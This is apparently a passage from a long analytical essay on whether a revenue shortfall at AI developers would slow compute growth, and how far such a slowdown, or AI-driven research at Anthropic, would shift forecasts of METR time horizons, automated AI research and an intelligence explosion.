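A developer that loses customers can move some chips to research, but it also loses revenue that pays for those chips. Suppose a developer splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers, and its revenue is 1.72 times its compute expense, as Anthropic's was in the third quarter. If customers cut their use by 40%, the developer can move a fifth of its chips to R&D, which raises R&D compute by 40%. But revenue falls to 1.03 times compute expense, which leaves almost nothing for staff. The developer would need outside money to keep the chips, and it would have to raise that money just after its revenue fell by 40%.

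Customers can leave much faster than developers can cancel their own contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had firmly committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes in the 12 months after September.

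Anthropic has time to adjust, because its cash and available credit would cover about two years of payments at that rate even with no revenue. OpenAI's plan depends on raising far more outside money, so its compute growth would probably slow sooner if investors lost confidence.

### When a cut would slow training

Whether a fall in total capex slows training depends mostly on whose revenue has disappointed. If the shortfall is mainly at smaller developers, neoclouds and companies whose AI projects failed, they will give up chips and rents will fall. OpenAI and Anthropic could then take a larger share of the chips at a lower price. If price-performance improves by 30% a year and prices fall to match, a developer has to spend 54% more each year to double its compute annually (2 ÷ 1.3). OpenAI could do that without spending a larger share of its revenue on compute if revenue grows 77% a year,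 as it plans. Quadrupling compute every year would require spending to triple annually. If rents didn't fall, even doubling compute would require spending to grow faster than OpenAI's planned revenue.

If frontier developers' own sales disappoint, spending cuts are likely to affect them first. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly half of all AI revenue, so a large, lasting revenue gap would probably involve weak sales at one or both. Developers with weak sales would sign fewer new contracts for compute, and cloud companies would reduce capex because their largest AI customers had stopped expanding. Many chips would be unused, but the developers wouldn't have the money to rent them.

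Developers could still protect their largest runs for a while by cutting experiments, and Google could protect DeepMind with advertising profit. Premise 4 is therefore weak if a mild slowdown starts elsewhere in the industry, at least for the first year or two. It is much stronger for the shortfall that the revenue-gap argument describes, where customers don't pay enough for the best models to fund the next ones.

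## How much later AI milestones arrive if compute grows more slowly

Premise 5 of the revenue-gap argument is that AI milestones will arrive later if a revenue shortfall slows the growth of frontier developers' compute. The estimates in this section mostly assume that researchers can't improve algorithms faster without more compute for experiments. The delay could be shorter if AI systems do much of the research themselves.

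In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measure progress by METR's time horizon. They argue that if compute grows half as fast, time horizon will also grow half as fast.

### What time horizon measures

METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because models succeed less often on longer tasks.

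Time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies across two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

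From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

### Why time horizon might grow in proportion to compute

The argument starts from the observation that OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of its models have both grown roughly exponentially. To estimate the compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D spending since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into operations, which involved some guesswork about chips and prices.

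The model links them with two equations. The first relates time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly change in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, because the model assumes compute is what limits research.

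Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k × E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, this rate settles down once A^β grows as fast as E^λ. From then on:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Algorithms therefore improve at a rate set by the growth of experiment compute. While compute is growing quickly, they need only months to adjust to a new rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the two equations combine into one:

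growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. Since time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant, which makes F a power law. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of time horizon will remain proportional to that of compute.

These growth rates are logarithmic, measured in doublings per year. Fourfold annual growth is two doublings a year, so half that rate is one doubling a year, or twofold growth.

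Including human researchers changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If it kept growing at that pace while the growth rate of compute halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. A company short of money would probably also hire fewer people, bringing the figure back towards 50%.

### A check on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the power law is right, a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

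The test used 30 data points. Some came from running Llama models on METR's tasks, and the others were time horizons inferred from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope fitted them well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute for a large model. Adjusting for such inefficiencies raised the R² to 0.949. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies time horizon by about 2.8.

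Two families are a small sample, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. The test also covers only the first equation, so it doesn't check the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments. Most of the predicted delay comes from that assumption.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth falls to 1.3-fold a year but algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold, time horizon doubles every 12 months. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the doubling time rises to 37 months.

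### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

OpenAI's spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025, runs to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under the projection and these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

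With that slowdown, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years for month-long tasks at 80% reliability and about two years for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows:

delay = doublings still needed when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

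A model that can complete month-long tasks 50% of the time needs further doublings before it can complete them 80% of the time. If the slowdown has already begun, each doubling takes longer.

The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A curved version of the model fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts that week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two. In that version, each doubling of time horizon takes more compute than the last, so more of the compute has to come after the slowdown.

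### Compute growth at the hardware-efficiency rate

OpenAI's plan still has spending growing. If funders stopped raising spending altogether, compute growth would eventually fall to the hardware-efficiency rate, about 1.3-fold a year. In the proportional model:

new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth) ÷ ln(new compute growth)

The table starts from fourfold compute growth and shows results for two initial doubling times, seven months (the 2019–2025 trend) and roughly four months (the trend of recent years).

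| Yearly compute growth | Doubling time, if 7 months before | Doubling time, if 4 months before |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2-fold | 14 | 8 |
| 1.6-fold | 21 | 12 |
| 1.3-fold | 37 | 21 |

The 1.6-fold row is the long-run result if spending can grow only 23% a year, in line with the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. At 1.6-fold growth, each doubling of compute takes about three times as long as before, and at 1.3-fold it takes more than five times as long.

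### Time horizons measured in 2026

Progress in 2026 was faster than the seven-month trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that this trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In January, Cotra guessed it would be 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for the model released two and a half months earlier.

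The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had warned in January that its test suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and by May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, twice what the old trend implied.

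At that pace, models would reach month-long tasks (about 170 hours) around the middle of 2027. Whitfill and colleagues forecast 2029 for uninterrupted compute growth, two years later. Models would also reach the milestone before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan was due to begin, so the four-year delay they predicted for it would disappear. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the forecast.

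The 2026 measurements raise doubts about strict proportionality, though they don't directly test a slowdown in compute growth, because total compute was still growing fast. OpenAI's R&D compute grew only about 2.7-fold in 2025, because serving customers took a larger share of the total. If fourfold growth goes with a seven-month doubling time, 2.7-fold growth should have lengthened the doubling time to about ten months, but it got shorter.

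Training runs may not have grown much either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in February that no leading developer had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a year earlier. They stressed that they were very unsure, because developers publish little about training.

One explanation for the faster pace is that developers found a better use for their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces what works. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. Once it uses a large part, its share can't rise much further, and it can't grow much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted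 that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the 2019–2025 trend is the better guide to how compute affects progress in the long run, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

Another explanation is that AI is already speeding up research, which the proportional model rules out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

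### How far the measurements can be trusted

The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months and more than two years if it doubles every 21 months.

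Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for a single power law. Part of the past growth in time horizon came from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, so the historical trend may overstate how much an extra unit of compute will achieve now.

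A bigger concern is that METR's main tasks are tidier than most real work. The November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimated 80% time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. The true gap may be smaller, because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and because the estimates convert scores from another index into time horizons.

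If a milestone requires AI to handle messy, practical work, though, closing a 33-fold gap would take five more doublings. Those would take less than two years at the current pace but about nine years if each took 21 months. A slowdown in compute would therefore delay such a milestone much more than one based on METR's benchmark tasks.

### When the slowdown begins

The delay can also be written in terms of how far away the milestone was when compute growth slowed:

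delay = time left at the old pace × (ln(old compute growth) ÷ ln(new compute growth) − 1)

If compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, a milestone that was one year away will instead be 5.3 years away, a delay of 4.3 years.

The table applies this to a model whose time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months. A year of work is about 2,000 hours.

| Compute growth falls to 1.3-fold | Delay to month-long tasks | Delay to year-long tasks | Delay to ten-year tasks |
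|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.0 years | 8.1 years | 12.8 years |
| In one year | None | 3.8 years | 8.5 years |
| In two years | None | None | 4.2 years |

Each year the slowdown is postponed shortens the delay by 4.3 years, until the milestone arrives before the slowdown does. If compute growth falls to 1.6-fold, all the delays are a little less than half as long.

The timing of a funding shortfall may therefore matter more than its size. The hyperscalers could probably keep raising spending at their recent pace until about 2029 without their debt reaching junk levels. If time horizon kept doubling every four months, models would be able to do year-long tasks by late 2028, and a slowdown in 2029 would be too late to delay this milestone. If it doubled every seven months instead, the milestone would be more than three years away, and a slowdown that began now would delay it by 14 years.

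These delays are too long if spending merely stops growing, because compute growth would then fall only gradually towards 1.3-fold. If developers' R&D compute followed the same path as the world's stock under flat spending, year-long tasks would arrive in about seven years, a delay of about five years instead of eight. The slowdown would also not affect model releases immediately, because developers need time to turn new compute into finished models, and those already in training would come out on schedule.

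### The AI Futures Project's smaller estimate

Slower growth in compute and staff added only about one year to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar estimate for AI 2027's predicted takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence. Progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, it would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030, a delay of up to a year.

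These delays may be shorter mainly because the forecasters assumed a milder slowdown. In the proportional model, a milestone five years away slips by one year if compute growth falls from fourfold to about 3.2-fold. That drop is much smaller than a fall to 1.3-fold, so the two models differ less than their headline results do.

They do differ on research. In the AI Futures Model, AI that automates coding helps researchers get more from the compute they have, so slower compute growth has less effect on progress.

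Whitfill and colleagues assume that every doubling of time horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Project's forecasters usually assume that later doublings take less, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, year-long tasks would be 18 months away instead of 23, and an immediate fall to 1.3-fold compute growth would delay them by 6.4 years instead of 8.1.

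Forecasters have little evidence on whether to assume accelerating or plain exponential growth. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that switching from the first assumption to the second moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, a much larger change than the one-year delay from slower growth in inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists this disagreement as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizon. Another is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

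In April, Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the current pace but nearly three years if time horizon doubled every 21 months. The forecast date would therefore depend much more on this guess if compute growth slowed.

So far, faster progress has moved these forecasts more than slower compute growth has. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Largely because of this and the lower requirement, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

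## Whether AI-driven research can make up for slower compute growth

The proportional model, in which AI progress slows as much as compute growth does, assumes that AI systems do little of the AI research. If AI could replace most human researchers, it might improve algorithms fast enough to make up for slower compute growth. In the extreme case, progress would keep accelerating with no new compute, a scenario forecasters call a software-only intelligence explosion.

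### When progress can accelerate without new chips

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each advance makes the next one harder. On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if each advance adds enough research ability to more than offset this. Adding research labour to the earlier equation for algorithms gives:

growth rate of A = k × L^α × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the multiplier from better algorithms, L is research labour (human or AI), E is compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose E stays fixed and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research labour by m%. Progress then accelerates if:

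m × α > β

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which by itself makes m about 1. If the AI researchers also get better at their work, m is higher.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which α is 0.55 and λ is 0.45. Each year, OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold and its staff 1.6-fold, while algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold. The equation reproduces those rates if β is about 0.7. In that case m has to exceed 1.28, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms would have to multiply research labour by more than 2.4. Running twice as many AI researchers wouldn't be enough, though it could be if they were also somewhat better.

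The data are too imprecise to show whether the condition holds, because the estimate of past algorithmic progress ranges from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. At the low end, research labour would have to grow 5.7-fold with each doubling of efficiency, and at the high end only 1.4-fold.

Narrowly missing the condition would make little difference at first. If m is 1 and β is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% longer than the one before. Progress would slow, but developers would still get many doublings without buying more chips.

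### Why experiments may hold research back

The usual objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. In the equation above, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. But the two may be complements, like the tasks in GATE:

research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If labour and compute both start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort can rise at most fourfold if ρ is −0.5, twofold if ρ is −1, and 1.4-fold if ρ is −2. Near that limit, only more compute can speed up research, so a shortage of money would slow AI progress again.

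Economists can try to estimate ρ from how AI companies have split their budgets between staff and compute, but these records are poor evidence. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, for example, may not reflect the market price of compute. AI companies also pay staff mainly in shares, which are worth hundreds of times what they were in 2017.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that some algorithms emerge only in larger training runs. If so, a developer whose training compute stopped growing would miss them, however many AI researchers it had.

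AI-driven research is unlikely to be limited by the number of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. But it also describes a July 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work, coordinate and recombine the results.

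### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI labour can speed up research comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

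*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, though AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. If labour and experiments matter about equally, research labour would have to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to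 be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic employees informally estimate the gain at about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the study.

Few outsiders expected this. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely.

The result matters for premise 5 because it suggests how much of a slowdown in compute growth AI-driven research could offset. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute doubles 3.8 times a year. If AI doubled that pace to 7.6 doublings, two would still come from compute and 5.6 from algorithms. If compute growth then fell to 1.3-fold a year, compute would supply only 0.4 doublings, but the total would be 6.0, or about 1.6 times the original pace. AI would therefore more than make up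 for slower compute growth, as long as algorithms kept improving just as fast with fewer additional experiments.

Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the view that extra labour can't help much without more compute. If limited compute capped the increase in research effort at a factor of two, for example, algorithms couldn't improve three times as fast. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, so Davidson moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of research and only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

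### How much the evidence supports

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

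The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, AI sped up progress about 1.3 times (1.4^0.8). That is the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for the year. The results for Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump in capability as well as they fit a lasting acceleration.

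Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so AI may be speeding up messier work less. Some of the acceleration in AI capabilities also began before AI labour could have caused much of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks factors other than AI labour probably mattered more in late 2025.

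Tadepalli's objection bears on funding because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Greenblatt's model gives a rough explanation. If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase in research effort, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

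METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this objection, because experiments use compute too. If Tadepalli is right, some of the acceleration that seems to come from AI replacing compute comes from AI and compute growing together, and that part would end if funding stopped.

### Forecasts of automated research in 2027

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. As recently as August, the project had reported that its dates had hardly changed.

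The November update forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

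Lifland and colleagues start from a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which is about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8). They then use several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much R&D AI automates | Late 2027 |
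| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing which ideas to test. The last three methods extend recent trends, so they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more research.

The date from the AI Futures Model is the least reliable. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The date comes from those simulations alone, so it relies on the model's most unusual cases just after the model had made a bad prediction. Also requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May gives later dates. The forecasters published quickly, call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary, and reached no strong conclusion about it.

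All these methods depend on METR's estimate or on other evidence about recent progress at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But future funding matters less for them than for longer forecasts, because they cover such a short period that developers have already installed or ordered many of the chips involved.

Other researchers have also moved towards early dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development (interview in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

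### Why Ege Erdil expects a later date

The researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%.

Erdil already doubted that a software-only explosion was likely before METR's study, arguing that research labour is a poor substitute for compute because algorithmic progress depends on experiments at growing scale. Erdil also argues that automating the whole economy requires abilities today's AI lacks, such as carrying out long projects in unfamiliar settings, and that developing them will take much more compute and data.

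METR's findings are evidence against a strict version of the argument about research labour, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the economy. AI could speed up research on well-defined problems in 2027 and still take many years to automate everything people do. The 2027 and 2040 dates therefore refer to different milestones and conflict less than they seem. But someone who expects automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence has to expect both milestones at about the same time, and Erdil doesn't.

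### What less compute does once AI does the research

In an adapted version of the AI Futures Model, a developer that loses 90% of its R&D compute just as AI is taking over research takes about six times as long to progress between two milestones. This is the median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The comparison is with a developer whose compute stays constant, not one whose compute keeps growing. The cut falls equally on experiments, AI researchers and training runs. A better algorithm makes only later training more useful, so it can't improve the training a developer has already done. With these assumptions, the slowdown is approximately:

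slowdown = 10^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, progress is about 5.6 times slower. The slowdown approaches tenfold if the difficulty of finding ideas rises very quickly. If it hardly rises, the slowdown is about threefold, the same as the fall in research effort. The model may underestimate the slowdown, because it treats training as one continuous run. Some advances require developers to train a model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

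The formula also works for other cuts if the first 10 is replaced with the factor by which compute falls. Using the median result, halving a developer's compute would make progress about 1.7 times slower. A revenue gap would usually slow compute growth rather than reduce the amount of compute. But a developer that can't pay its rent could lose much of its compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project roughly estimate that limiting capabilities R&D to 15% of developers' compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They define capabilities R&D broadly, including AI agents that help with research and any safety work that also improves models. The estimate holds only if developers can't get around the limit by relabelling research, so the proposal includes independent audits.

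In their example, a developer starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities R&D, so a 15% cap cuts that compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the developer's total compute quadrupled every year, its capabilities R&D compute would return to the original amount under the cap in a little over a year. That is close to Larsen and Dean's estimated delay, though the match may be a coincidence. If funding also stopped rising and total compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, returning to the original amount would take about five and a half years.

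A developer short of money might make a similar shift to earn more revenue. In Larsen and Dean's example, reducing capabilities R&D to 19% of compute raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

### How the timing of automation changes the effect of funding

A funding stop can't delay automation that comes soon, because firm contracts and data centres already under construction will keep adding compute for a while. If automation is still a decade away, most of the progress towards it will depend on compute that nobody has paid for yet.

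The table assumes that spending stops rising at the end of 2027 and that compute growth slows a year later, from twofold to 1.3-fold per year. The middle column applies the proportional model, and the last column assumes that AI research offsets half of the slowdown.

| Automation date without a funding stop | Delay in the proportional model | Delay if AI offsets half the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
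| End of 2027 | None | None |
| End of 2030 | 3.3 years | 0.9 years |
| End of 2035 | 11.5 years | 3.2 years |
| End of 2040 | 19.7 years | 5.4 years |

The longest estimated delays are too long if spending recovers after a few years, as telecommunications investment began to do in 2003. But the difference between early and late dates would remain.

If funding stops after AI has automated research, progress keeps accelerating on the existing chips as long as the condition for a software-only explosion holds. Otherwise, the stop can delay the more capable AI that forecasters expect to follow.

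Automation probably comes soon if the feedback from AI research is strong, but developers have to wait for more compute and better data if it is weak. A forecast that takes both possibilities seriously has two clusters of dates. Erdil's numbers are a rough example, although they mix superhuman AI with full automation. A 20% chance before 2029 is about ten percentage points a year. Reaching 50% by the end of 2040 adds 30 points over 12 years, or only 2.5 points a year.

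A funding stop at the end of 2027 would leave the early cluster of forecasts almost unchanged and spread out the late one. Kokotajlo puts more than half the probability before 2029, so his median date would hardly move. On the table's assumptions, Erdil's median would move from 2040 to about 2046 if AI offset half the slowdown, and to about 2060 if it offset none. The change would be smaller if Erdil already expects compute growth to slow to less than twofold a year.
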